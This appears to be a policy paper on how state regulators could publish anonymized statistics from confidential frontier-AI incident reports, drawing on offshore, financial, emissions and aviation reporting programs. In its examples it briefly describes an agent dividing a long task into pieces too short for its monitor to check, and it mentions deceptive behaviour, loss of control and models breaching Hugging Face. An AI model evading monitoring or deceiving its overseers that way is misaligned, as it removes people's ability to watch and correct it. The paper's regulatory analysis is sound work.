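Even without the company's name, the date and the ten-minute rule are clues to its identity, and "research agent" and "cluster monitor" may be the names of internal products.

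The quotation may also reveal which model wrote it, because models have recognizable writing styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek and trained a classifier to tell which had written each passage. The classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time on new passages, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Much of the signal came from word choice. But the classifier could still detect differences after another AI model had rewritten, translated or summarized the text, so some of the signal was in the content.

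That accuracy wouldn't carry over directly to an incident report. The researchers had plenty of text from each of five known models, while a journalist might have one quoted sentence from a model that the company never released. But an unreleased model may write much like the company's public models, and the journalist needs only a good guess. If a developer uses its own model to draft the incident report, the text around any quotations may also carry that model's style, and paraphrasing it with a second model may not remove the clues.

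An official should write any public description from the coded facts rather than by editing the developer's text. The invented statement might become "An agent divided a long task into parts that were too short for monitoring to examine." This omits the date, product names, time limit and quotation, but keeps the cause. The agency would still have to wait until developers had fixed the weakness before publishing it.

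More detailed reports are also risky because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, an attacker could cause an incident at a company to force it to describe its confidential systems in a report. They recommend separating the evidence a company keeps for investigators from what anyone discloses, and giving different readers different amounts of detail. Investigators trying to reproduce an incident need much more detail than the public does.

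### What categories leave out

If the agency coded the invented statement only as "model evaded monitoring: yes", it would lose the most useful part. Another developer could read the one-sentence description and check whether its own monitor skips short jobs, but a count would not give it enough detail to do this. This is the main argument for publishing narratives, and the reason aviation regulators publish accounts of incidents with identifying details removed.

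Causes are especially hard to classify when AI agents are involved. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that an agent can cause the same harm by choosing the wrong tool, giving the right tool the wrong instructions, or using tools in a bad order. The tool may also malfunction, or an outsider may have hidden malicious instructions in something the agent read. Each of these causes calls for a different remedy. In some incidents every component works as intended and the failure comes from how they interact, so a question such as "which component failed?" has no correct answer.

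A longer list of causes would capture more of this, but with five developers and ten possible causes, most categories would contain one developer or none.

One compromise is to apply the threshold rule to causes. The agency would publish a description of how something went wrong only after at least three developers had reported the same kind of failure, and the description would have to fit all of them. A statement such as "At least three developers reported agents dividing tasks to avoid monitoring" is anonymized and aggregated, so even a strict reading of California's law should allow it. But a new kind of failure usually appears at one company first, which is when a warning would help most. Under this rule, the agency could not warn other developers until two more had reported it. To publish sooner, the agency could ask the first company for permission to release a description that the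 company had checked for identifying details.

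## How other regulators publish pooled figures from few firms

Several public bodies publish statistics from reports they must keep confidential, and a state AI office could copy some of their methods. These bodies differ in how many companies report to them and whether they can punish those companies.

| Program | Who reports | Who publishes | Can the publisher penalize those who report? |
|---|---|---|---|
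| SafeOCS | Offshore oil and gas companies | US Bureau of Transportation Statistics | No |
| Ransomware trends | Banks and other financial institutions | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | Yes |
| Greenhouse gas reporting | Large emitters, and suppliers of fuels and gases | US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Yes |
| EU incident summaries | Companies, through national authorities | EU cybersecurity agency (ENISA) | No |
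| Mineral statistics | Mining and processing companies | US Geological Survey | No |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers | NASA | No |
| Cyber incident reports under CIRCIA, a 2022 law | Companies that run critical infrastructure | US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Partly: it can subpoena companies that fail to report |

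### Offshore equipment failures

Companies that run oil and gas wells in US federal waters must report failures of certain safety equipment to a program called SafeOCS. The rules cover valves that shut off the flow from a well, and well control equipment such as blowout preventers, which seal a well if the pressure in it gets too high. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), sponsors the program, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal statistics office in a different department, runs it.

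Few companies contribute to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' pooled figures on equipment failures. Its *Oil and Gas Production Safety System Events* (2023) counts 95 valve failures in 2023, reported by 13 of the 40 active companies. Its *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) covers 337 failures from 9 of 22 companies. In 2017, only eight companies reported any valve failures, about the number of large developers that California's law is thought to cover.

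A federal law for statistical agencies, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, protects everything that companies send to SafeOCS. The Bureau can use the reports only for statistics. It can't show them to BSEE, to the police or to someone who files a freedom of information request. When a report arrives, SafeOCS automatically emails BSEE the company's name, the date and a reference number. BSEE can therefore check that a company has reported, and could count each company's reports, but it can't learn from the email what failed.

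The Bureau publishes a lot from these few contributors. Its valve report breaks down failures by type of valve, cause, method of discovery and repair. Companies blamed wear and tear for 83 percent of the failures they reported in surface valves. For valves below the surface, the most common cause was a design problem, but only five failures were reported. In the well control report, reported failures fell by 35 percent from 2022 to 2023, and by 37 percent after the Bureau adjusted for industry activity, measured by the number of days the equipment was in use or under maintenance. According to SafeOCS, the program also updates online charts every month, and in January 2026 it released a special report on one type of valve that pooled failures from 2017 to 2024.

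Some of these figures would fail a threshold rule. The well control report describes a single failure in 2023 that released 48 barrels of fluid into the sea. Anyone who already knew which company had the spill would learn that it had reported the failure to SafeOCS. They would also learn the size of the spill, if that wasn't already public.

The company charts carry more risk. The well control report identifies companies by number and shows each one's share of failures beside its share of the industry's activity over seven years. A reader who knows roughly how many wells each company worked on could try to match the numbers to names. But the same breakdown shows a difference that a single industry total would hide. Companies two and three did about the same amount of work but reported very different numbers of failures, which could reflect their equipment, their maintenance or a failure to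 report.

The valve report has a similar chart, with letters in place of company names, that splits each company's failures between surface and subsurface valves. BSEE knows how many reports each company sent and has its own records of other failures, so it might be able to match the letters to companies. It would then learn which kinds of valve failed at each company, which the email was designed to keep from it. Nobody seems to have published such a match, but an agency should still test whether the regulator could identify companies from the figures it publishes.

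Companies do not report every failure to SafeOCS, even though reports are confidential and required by law. The Bureau searched BSEE's permit applications, inspection records and other files and found another 99 valve failures in 2023 that companies had not reported. Of these, 48 were at ten companies that had reported none. SafeOCS had received reports of about half of the known failures. Participation in the well control program may also have fallen. According to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*, 18 of 25 active companies reported at least one failure in 2017. In 2023, 9 of 22 did, though some of the other 13 may have had nothing to report.

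The main drawback of this arrangement is that BSEE can't use the details of a report to order a repair. The rules partly make up for this by requiring companies to send each failure report to the equipment's manufacturer as well, which can correct a faulty design. The Bureau withholds the exact locations of failures from the public.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics will release information that could identify a company only with explicit consent, according to PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Barriers Get Reporting Renewal*. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Bureau asked for public comments on renewing the whole information collection.

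### Ransomware payments

Banks and other financial institutions in the United States must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, part of the Treasury. The reports are secret by law, and a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed one. But the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to periodically publish information about patterns and trends in the reports.

FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) draws on 7,395 reports about 4,194 ransomware incidents, in which criminals lock or steal an organization's data and demand money. Reported payments rose to about $1.1 billion in 2023, then fell to $734 million in 2024 after the authorities disrupted two of the largest ransomware groups. FinCEN also gives each year's median payment, the most attacked industries and the number of incidents involving each group's software. It can name the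 software because it is protecting the banks and their customers, not the criminals. An AI regulator could similarly name an outside tool or a hacking group involved in several developers' incidents, provided the name didn't identify a single developer.

FinCEN does not seem to require a minimum number of contributors before it publishes a figure. One table lists a single ransom payment in the digital currency Tether, for exactly $125,000, and two in Litecoin, for a total of $82,687. Either company that paid in Litecoin could subtract its own payment from the total to learn the other's. The company that paid in Tether could infer that somebody had reported its payment, even though the law forbids its bank from telling it so.

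These disclosures probably do little harm, because a very large number of companies could have made the payments and the table gives no dates or industries. But an AI regulator that published a table cell with a count of one would be describing one of perhaps six companies.

FinCEN's preparation of the data is a better model. Staff checked each report, removed duplicates and false matches, grouped the rest into incidents, and dated each incident by when it happened. Earlier editions used the date a bank filed its report, which can make an old attack look new. Cal OES will face the same choice in California's annual report, because the law defines the report's contents by when the agency reviewed an incident.

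FinCEN warns that its figures include only activity that institutions noticed and reported, and may include attempted as well as completed payments. More than half of the incidents have no information about how the attackers communicated with their victims, and FinCEN lists these in a separate row marked "unknown".

The report also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check pooled figures. It gives two totals for 2013 to 2021: about $2.4 billion in payments from 3,075 reports that FinCEN received, and about $1.56 billion in suspicious activity from 3,038 reports of incidents in those years. The different definitions may explain the gap, but outsiders can't recalculate either total because the reports are confidential. FinCEN also describes 376 as both the number of reports that mention the ransomware Akira and the number of Akira incidents. The difference matters because the whole data set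 has nearly two reports for every incident. An AI office that publishes totals from confidential documents should have someone who didn't prepare them check the labels and recalculate the sums.

### Confidential greenhouse gas data

EPA collects emissions data from thousands of industrial sites and suppliers. Unlike reports under the state AI laws, this information is public unless it qualifies as confidential under the Clean Air Act. EPA set general rules for which kinds of data qualify, because judging each company's claims separately would have taken too long.

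For the confidential data, EPA publishes totals and averages that meet four criteria, listed in EPA's *Confidential Business Information for GHG Reporting*:

1. at least four separate facilities or suppliers, with no common owner or operator, contribute to the figure;
2. no single owner or operator contributes more than *x* percent of it;
3. no two owners or operators contribute more than *y* percent of it;
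4. nobody can work out a company's confidential data by combining the figure with other published data, or with any other data that companies or the public are likely to have.

EPA keeps *x* and *y* secret. It originally proposed a minimum of three contributors, according to a summary by the environmental consultancy ALL4. With a fourth contributor, two companies that share their figures with each other can no longer work out another company's figure exactly.

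In the invented table of AI incidents, four developers contributed to both the total of 20 and the 14 incidents of deceptive behavior. Both figures would just meet EPA's minimum, though EPA might still have to withhold them because of the secret percentages. If developer D had reported nothing, EPA could not have published either figure. The fourth criterion would also be hard to meet for AI incidents, because so much about them is already public.

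EPA did not have to consult anyone about these criteria, but it expected strong interest, so its *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2014) invited comments on a draft and listed the data the agency was considering pooling. An AI office could do the same before its first report, so that developers could point out risks officials had missed and scientists could say which figures they needed. Consulting before the office knows the results would also make it harder to lobby against a particular embarrassing number.

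The notice cites an older EPA regulation that directs staff to consider other ways of releasing useful information, including averaging data over several years and asking the company for consent. EPA pooled the data mainly to improve the national emissions inventory, which the United States submitted every year under the UN climate convention. Pooling allowed EPA to use companies' confidential information in the inventory without giving their individual reports to an international body.

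EPA avoids collecting some especially sensitive data. Companies enter the numbers behind their emissions calculations into an online tool, which checks the results when they file. EPA doesn't keep the numbers, but companies have to keep fuller records in case it wants to inspect them. An AI regulator could use such a tool to check, for instance, that a developer's reported rate of monitoring failures matched its underlying counts. This approach protects companies' data, but it also prevents EPA from including that data in pooled statistics.

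A statistical series also lasts only as long as the reporting requirement behind it. In 2025, EPA proposed ending greenhouse gas reporting for every type of source except petroleum and natural gas systems.

### European incident summaries

Telecommunications companies report serious outages and security breaches to their national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA every year. ENISA then publishes totals for Europe without naming companies or countries. In the early 2020s, these totals covered roughly 150 to 170 incidents a year, grouped by cause and by the services affected. ENISA also adds up the hours of service that users lost, so readers can see whether a year with fewer incidents also had less disruption.

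NIS 2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, created a similar system for many other industries. Each country must send ENISA a summary every three months that includes "anonymised and aggregated data" on significant incidents. The American states use almost the same phrase. Here the national authority pools the data, so ENISA need not learn which companies had the incidents.

The two stages help because each country adds different companies. A country with one large telephone company can't safely publish its total, but that company's incidents are hard to pick out in a Europe-wide total. California, New York and Illinois would gain little by pooling their AI incidents, because mostly the same developers will report to all three.

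Pooling in stages also makes the final figures harder to check. If ENISA receives only national totals, it can't tell whether one company operating in ten countries accounts for most of the European figure, or whether several countries have counted the same incident. A national AI office that received only state totals would have the same problem, so at least one body needs to see which developer filed each report.

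### Minerals, aviation and cyberattacks

The US Geological Survey deals with even smaller groups of companies than the AI regulators do. According to EPA's 2014 notice, the Survey collects data from thousands of mineral companies and must by law protect what they provide. Some minerals have only one or two American producers, and for those the Survey often prints a "W", for "withheld", in place of the figure.

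For years the United States had one commercial lithium producer, in Nevada, and the U.S. Geological Survey withheld its output. As a result, the Survey had to leave American production out of its world total. It reported the country's dependence on imports only as more than 25 percent, which still showed readers that the United States imported a significant part of its lithium.

By contrast, the Survey publishes American production of rare earths, although nearly all of it comes from one mine at Mountain Pass, California. The mine's owner already reports its output to investors, so the Survey's figure reveals little that isn't public.

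NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System publishes descriptions of individual events. Since 1975, it has received more than two million voluntary reports of mistakes and dangerous situations from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes identifying details before adding accounts to a public database, and typically gives the month and a six-hour period of the day instead of the exact time. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to an agency that isn't a regulator.

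NASA warns users not to treat the number of aviation safety reports as a measure of how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise may mean only that pilots have become more interested in a problem. The published accounts are unlikely to identify a pilot, since thousands might have had a similar experience in the same month. An account of an AI model disabling its monitoring in a given month could identify the developer, because it might fit only one.

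The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has the closest wording to California's law. It requires CISA to publish quarterly reports with "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations". CISA can therefore publish more than counts, such as descriptions of attack methods and advice to companies on preventing them. The law also bars governments from regulating a company on the basis of information they obtained solely through its report.

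Companies don't have to report under the law until CISA's final rules take effect. CISA proposed the rules in April 2024 and later postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. It estimated that the rules would cover more than 300,000 organizations, so it should rarely have too few contributors to publish a figure. Duplicate reports are a bigger concern. Wei and Heim cite a government finding that 22 federal agencies administered at least 45 requirements for companies to report cyber incidents, some of which overlapped.

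### Separating collection from enforcement

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail, pharmaceuticals and healthcare. Regulators usually collect mandatory company reports, while other agencies mostly collect reports to learn from them. Wei and Heim find that few systems try both to improve safety and to hold companies responsible, because someone who expects a fine will be reluctant to describe a mistake candidly. They add that a regulator may prefer not to look for incidents that reflect badly on its own work.

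This is an argument for giving AI incident reports to a body that can't punish developers. SafeOCS shows that such a body can receive compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones. But there is only weak evidence that companies report more when the body can't punish them. SafeOCS learned of only about half of the known valve failures in 2023. NASA also runs a confidential system for railroads, modeled on the aviation one. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

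The aviation system had other advantages. It offers people who report incidents protection from some penalties, and its founders involved the industry early. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would cooperate as readily, because they compete intensely and have been unwilling to share technical information. Labor unions help run some of the other voluntary aviation programs, but AI companies have almost no unions.

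Enforcement can also make reporting more useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average, possibly because companies took more care knowing they would have to report a breach. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13 percent in states that closed this loophole.

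A regulator can also publish pooled data without a separate statistics office. BSEE (2025) publishes injury and illness rates for the offshore industry from forms that 52 companies sent to it directly. But an injury rate is less revealing than an account of why a safety valve failed, and BSEE's rates draw on more contributors than SafeOCS has.

FinCEN can fine banks that fail to report and still receives thousands of ransomware reports. But those banks are mostly reporting crimes by other people, and filing protects them, so a bank has good reason to file even when it is unsure whether a payment is suspicious. AI developers are more like the offshore companies, because they would be reporting their own failures. That gives a developer good reason not to file when it is unsure whether its model's deception increased catastrophic risk.

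California partly separates collecting reports from enforcing the law. Cal OES receives the reports, while only the state's Attorney General can sue developers for civil penalties. But SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other state agencies, so enforcement lawyers may still read them. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives incident reports directly.

A state could keep these compulsory reports and ask developers to send more detailed information separately to a statistics office. Developers would still have to report an incident to Cal OES, but they could tell the statistics office how long it went unnoticed and which safeguard failed. The office would need a law like the one that protects SafeOCS, since a promise of confidentiality might not protect the information from a subpoena. Wei and Heim similarly suggest that pursuing both aims could require separate systems. This arrangement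 would be worth trying, but the railroad program suggests that many developers might not take part unless the law required it.

### What carries over to AI

An AI office can adopt much of the routine work without new legislation. It can publish draft release criteria, as EPA did, and group duplicate reports into incidents, as FinCEN does. It can also search other records for incidents that developers didn't report. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics can search permit and inspection files for unreported failures, but a state AI office would have to rely mostly on news coverage and developers' own disclosures.

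The detail in the offshore reports is much harder to copy, even though a similar number of companies contributes. In the well control report, the Bureau discloses that nine of 22 active companies reported failures but doesn't name them. There are 497,420 ways to choose nine companies from 22. Readers can guess that the busiest companies are probably among the nine, but much uncertainty remains. If five of six AI developers reported incidents, there would be only six possible groups, and each developer that reported could rule out the group that excluded it.

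AI incidents may also be easier to trace to a company than offshore ones. Most offshore companies use the same kinds of valves, which wear out in similar ways, so readers can't easily tell whose valve wore out. A failure in an AI developer's internal monitoring may involve software that no other developer has. An incident must also be extraordinary to meet the state laws' definition, which makes readers more likely to have heard about it.

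For the rarest incidents, an AI office will be most like the Geological Survey when the Survey has only one lithium producer to report on. It will rarely be able to publish a precise number unless the developer consents or has already published the figure, as the owner of the Mountain Pass mine did.

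## Writing the annual report

An agency with five to ten reporting developers needs only a few people and a spreadsheet to prepare its annual report, but officials have to design the tables before they see the incidents. Otherwise, they may design a table that hides or exposes a particular company, even without meaning to.

1. Before the reporting year begins, the agency chooses its tables, ranges and coding rules, its minimum number of contributors, its value of p and its policy on zeros. It invites comments on everything except p.
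2. After the year ends, it asks developers for anything missing, groups duplicate reports into incidents and has two people code the descriptions.
3. It tests every cell, every number in the notes and every difference between the new figures and those already public.
4. It merges, widens or withholds whatever fails, then repeats the tests.
5. People outside the team try to identify a company from the draft.
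6. Each developer checks the facts that the agency took from its reports.
7. The agency publishes the report and records what it released.

An agency that is short of time before its first deadline should drop the comment period before it drops a test.

The outside testers should include different kinds of reader. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), which is guidance for British officials, distinguishes motivated intruders, such as journalists looking for a story, from people who recognize somebody without trying. A former reporter with a search engine could stand in for the first kind, and an engineer who knows the industry for the second. For each line of the draft, they would write down which company they suspect, how sure they are and why. The agency should not tell them whether they are right, because that would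 itself be a disclosure. With five developers, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, so one correct guess is weak evidence that a line identifies a company. But the agency should rewrite a line if a tester names the right company and cites a news story, or if the line leads testers confidently to the wrong company. Officials have to do the competitors' subtractions themselves, since outsiders may not see any developer's figures.

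When developers check the facts, each should see only what the agency recorded about it. Developer A would see its 12 incidents and any sentence based on its reports. It could point out that the agency had counted an incident twice, or object that a sentence revealed a trade secret, but it could not ask for a milder conclusion. The agency should take objections in writing and keep them, so that an auditor can see what changed and why.

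The permanent record should list each published figure, the companies behind it, the test results and any permissions. Without it, next year's staff can't check whether a new figure reveals the confidential data behind an old one. The record would be as sensitive as the reports. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, California's public-records exemption mentions the reports but not the worksheets an agency makes from them. Cal OES should therefore ask its lawyers how to protect such worksheets before creating them.

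### Advice to the states

Published advice has focused on what developers should report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how California triages incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its management of AI risks for years. They add that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their co-author Michael Chen has since joined Cal OES.

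*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers also report near misses and that regulators make sure the whole industry learns from each failure. Counting near misses would make some figures easier to publish. If C and D had each reported one near miss involving loss of control, that row would have had four contributors instead of two, and its total of eight would have passed even with p at 30. But the agency could not then publish separate counts for near misses and incidents that hurt people, because that would reveal the original total of six.

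### The notes

Readers can't interpret a total without knowing how many developers could have contributed to it and how many replied. California's law requires developers to report incidents but not to confirm that they had none. If a developer files nothing, it may have had no incidents, missed one or decided the law doesn't apply to it. The agency should therefore ask every developer to file a nil return if it has nothing to report.

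Some lawyers will hesitate to sign a nil return. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid written records of AI harms because plaintiffs could use them in court. A nil return records no harm, but it becomes awkward if the company later discovers an incident. "We know of no incident that meets the definition" is easier to sign than "no incident occurred".

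Nil returns matter most when there are few incidents to count, as may be the case in California's first report. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the three states' definition by the end of November 2026. If all five developers have signed nil returns, "no incidents" means that each of them says it had none, but without any nil returns it may mean only that nobody filed.

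The agency shouldn't publish the number of nil returns, though, because readers could work out from it how many developers contributed to the total. British law forbids publishing the exact number of businesses behind a figure if there are fewer than five, according to the Government Analysis Function. The agency can instead say that all five developers replied, either with incident reports or with a nil return, and that at least three of them reported incidents. B could then infer only that A had at most 14 incidents, which is 17 percent above A's actual number.

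Each annual report should print the current definition of an incident and the rule for counting repeated failures. Without a rule, one agency could count 20 mistaken visa applications as 20 incidents and another as one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the treatment of repeats as an unsolved problem. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn New York that transparency will be unreliable until standards for incident reports exist.

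The definitions are also likely to change. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The governor already supports wider incident reporting. In the first year of a new definition, the agency should publish the total under both the old and new definitions, if the difference between the two totals passes the tests. Otherwise readers may attribute a change in the total to the models when it came from the new definition.

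California's report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a backlog would make the total too low. The agency could publish the number of reports received as well, but if it had received 23 and reviewed 20, readers could work out that three were unreviewed, and those three might all come from one developer. It could avoid both problems by setting a cut-off date, such as 31 October, and reviewing everything filed by then before it publishes. The next report should start from the cut-off date so that it includes incidents reported between then and publication.

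**Reports from the public.** The agency should list reports from the public on a separate line, showing both how many it received and how many it reviewed, because it doesn't have to review them all. If a member of the public and a developer report the same incident, the agency should count it in the developers' total.

**Amendments.** Developers may amend their reports later, so the agency should state in the notes the date it finalized its figures and when it will publish corrections.

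**Withheld figures.** In the notes, the agency should distinguish figures it withheld to protect a company's data from information it left out for public safety or another legal reason. It should not state which test a figure failed. If it wrote "too few contributors" beside "loss of control", developer A would know that at most one other developer had reported such an incident.

### Asking a company's permission

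In Britain, the Statistics of Trade Act 1947 bars tables that would disclose information about an individual business unless the business consents in writing. An AI agency could ask A, the largest contributor in the invented case, to accept weaker protection for its figure or to let the agency publish it.

When p is 30, weaker protection is enough to release the total of 20, but printing A's 12 beside it would be unsafe. C could subtract A's 12 and its own 2 from the total and learn that B had at most 6 incidents, only 20 percent above the true 5. In general, the agency should remove the consenting company's figure from the total and test the remainder as a separate cell.

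With p at 10, the remaining eight incidents pass, and A's permission allows a fuller table.

| | Without permission | With A's permission | What readers learn about the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 20 | 20, including 12 at A | 8 incidents |
| Deceptive behavior | 10 to 19 | 10 to 19, including 8 at A | 3 to 8 incidents |
| Loss of control | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9, including 4 at A | 0 to 5 incidents |

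Readers now know that one developer accounts for 60 percent of the incidents, which the total alone wouldn't show. But publishing A's figure also reveals information about companies that didn't give permission. Everyone learns that no other developer had more than eight incidents, and B can subtract its own count to learn that C, D and E had three between them. The agency still needs B's permission, as well as A's, to publish the exact number of losses of control.

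A request for permission can itself reveal confidential information. If the agency approached only A and B about the loss-of-control figure, each could guess why. The agency should ask all five developers the same questions before the year begins, and never say who refused.

California's law makes it hard to print A's figure in the annual report, since a named company's count is neither anonymized nor aggregated. New York and Illinois have more flexibility because their reports may include other information relevant to frontier model safety. Weaker protection avoids this problem because the published figure is still an industry total. A can also publish its own count at any time, so the agency should ask whether it plans to and test the table as if readers already knew that count.

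### Publishing with other governments

California, New York, Illinois and the EU will receive reports about many of the same incidents. If each publishes its own statistics, readers may misread the differences between them, as well as subtract one total from another. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, while California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. The EU could therefore count one incident where California counts none. Even the European count would be debatable. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding.

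The three states could use the same categories immediately, since they share a definition. They could probably share only one row with the EU, for incidents that killed or seriously injured someone, and only for developers that all four governments cover. Each government could add its own rows. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions cause friction because they determine legal duties, but that several classification systems can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. They also describe a common reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, intended as a global benchmark. It counts only events that led to harm, so it would omit the American category of deceptive behavior, which doesn't require harm.

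The governments also need to count incidents over the same period. If they count by filing date, some incidents will fall in different years because the governments' deadlines differ. They could instead count incidents that developers discovered by 30 September, and do the count after 15 October, when California's 15-day deadline for the last of them expires. The states' forms don't have to include the discovery date, so the agencies would have to request it.

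A common release date matters because an agency that publishes later has to consider what readers could infer by combining its tables with the earlier ones, and may have to withhold figures that would otherwise be safe. The earliest the three states could publish together is 1 January 2029, when Illinois's first report is due. They would also have to withhold the same figures, since an exact number from one state could reveal what another had published only as a range.

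Whoever tests the combined tables has to see which developer filed each report. New York's agency has discretion to send both incident reports and risk-assessment summaries to other governmental entities, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California and Illinois may send incident reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but neither state's law clearly allows sending them to another state. The simplest solution is a box on the form that developers can tick to let the agencies compare their reports. Alternatively, a federal statistics office could compile the table, since all three states may share incident reports with the federal government. The EU would need a separate arrangement under its own confidentiality rules.

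A federal form might bring common categories sooner. In October 2026 the White House put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials, as Hoefer describes. All three states can accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, but the Illinois General Assembly added the condition that the federal rule require independent audits.

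### A specimen report

The left column below is a complete short report on the invented case, with p set to 10 and no permissions. The dates and the numbers of public reports are also invented. The middle column shows how an agency might get each part wrong.

| Specimen | Poor version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This report covers incidents filed from 1 November 2027 to 31 October 2028. The agency has reviewed every developer report filed in that period. | The agency received 23 reports and reviewed 20. | All three remaining reports may come from one developer. |
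| The law covered five developers. All five either reported an incident or confirmed that they knew of none. At least three reported incidents. | Four developers reported incidents. The fifth released no new model this year. | B can closely estimate A's figure, and anyone can identify E. |
| Developers reported 20 critical safety incidents. Repeated failures with the same cause count once. | Developers reported a number of incidents. | Readers learn almost nothing. |
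| Deceptive behavior: 10 to 19. Loss of control causing death or injury: 1 to 9. Unauthorized access to model weights causing death or injury: 0. Harm from a catastrophic risk: 0. | There were six losses of control, including one at a hospital in June. | B can work out A's count, and a journalist can find the hospital. |
| The agency gives types as ranges because exact counts could reveal one developer's figure. It left out nothing on other grounds. | The agency omitted some information, as the law requires. | Readers can't tell whether the agency protected a company or concealed a danger. |
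| The public filed 31 reports. The agency reviewed 12 and included none in the figures above. | The total includes reports from the public. | Readers can't separate developers' reports from outsiders' allegations. |
| The legal definition did not change this year. The agency will publish any corrections with its next report. | Correction, 3 March: the total is 19. | Readers learn that somebody withdrew an incident, and roughly when. |

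In a year without incidents, the agency could publish the same page with zeros in place of the total and the ranges. It would also replace the sentence about at least three developers with "All five developers confirmed that they knew of no incident."

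## What a small count of incidents can and cannot show

Suppose an agency publishes a figure showing that developers reported four critical safety incidents in a year. As a count of reported incidents, the figure needs no margin of error. But it is weak evidence of how often such incidents tend to happen or whether they are becoming more common, which is what most readers will want to know. Chance has a large effect on small counts, and the count also depends on what the law covers and what developers notice.

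### How much chance can explain

The simplest way to estimate the effect of chance is to assume that incidents happen independently of each other and at a steady rate. The number in a year then follows the Poisson distribution. If the underlying rate is λ incidents a year, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

If incidents occur independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of a year with none is e^(−λ). At a rate of three a year, that is about 5 percent, the usual cutoff, so a year with no incidents is compatible with a true rate of up to about three. A rate of two would produce such a year about one time in seven. Two consecutive years with no incidents would lower the limit to about 1.5 a year.

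A count of four incidents in a year gives a lower limit of 1.1 a year for the true rate and an upper limit of 10.2. Only 2.5 percent of years would have four or more incidents if the true rate were 1.1, and only 2.5 percent would have four or fewer if it were 10.2. The table gives the same limits for other counts.

| Incidents counted in a year | Lowest compatible rate | Highest compatible rate |
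|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.9 |

If the agency publishes a range, readers should use the lower limit for the smallest value in the range and the upper limit for the largest. In the specimen report, "1 to 9" losses of control is compatible with rates from one every 40 years to 17 a year.

Changes between years are even harder to interpret. Suppose the count rises from 5 to 10. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the 15 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like 15 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction, is about 0.30, so the rise could easily be luck. These counts are compatible with anything from a fall of more than a third in the underlying rate to a sevenfold rise. A rise from 15 to 30 is also a doubling, but the chance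 of a split at least that uneven is only about 0.04, so luck is probably not the explanation. After a year with no incidents, there would have to be six in the next year for the chance to be that low. A loss of control that killed someone would call for a response after the first incident.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect serious AI incidents to become more frequent, so the rate is unlikely to be steady. If it rises predictably through the year, the year's total still follows a Poisson distribution, and the limits apply to the year's average rate. The assumption that incidents are independent matters much more than the assumption of a steady rate.

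### When one cause produces many incidents

If an agency counted the 20 visa applications from Anthropic's model as independent incidents, the table would give a rate of 12 to 31 a year, even though all 20 were evidence of only one failure.

If every underlying cause produces three incidents, a rise from 15 incidents to 30 is a rise from five causes to ten, and the probability of a change at least that large occurring by chance rises from 0.04 to 0.30. Similarly, if 20 incidents came from five causes that produced four each, the range of underlying rates compatible with that count widens to between about 6 and 47 incidents a year.

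An agency can reduce this problem by counting repeated failures with the same cause only once, as the specimen report does. But incidents at different companies can also share a cause. If one outside firm runs test environments for several developers, a single mistake by that firm could lead to an incident at each developer.

Reports can also cluster in time when the incidents did not. Matias and Zhang observe that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A year's count can therefore rise because one well-publicized incident led developers to find others from earlier months or years.

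### The Hugging Face breach

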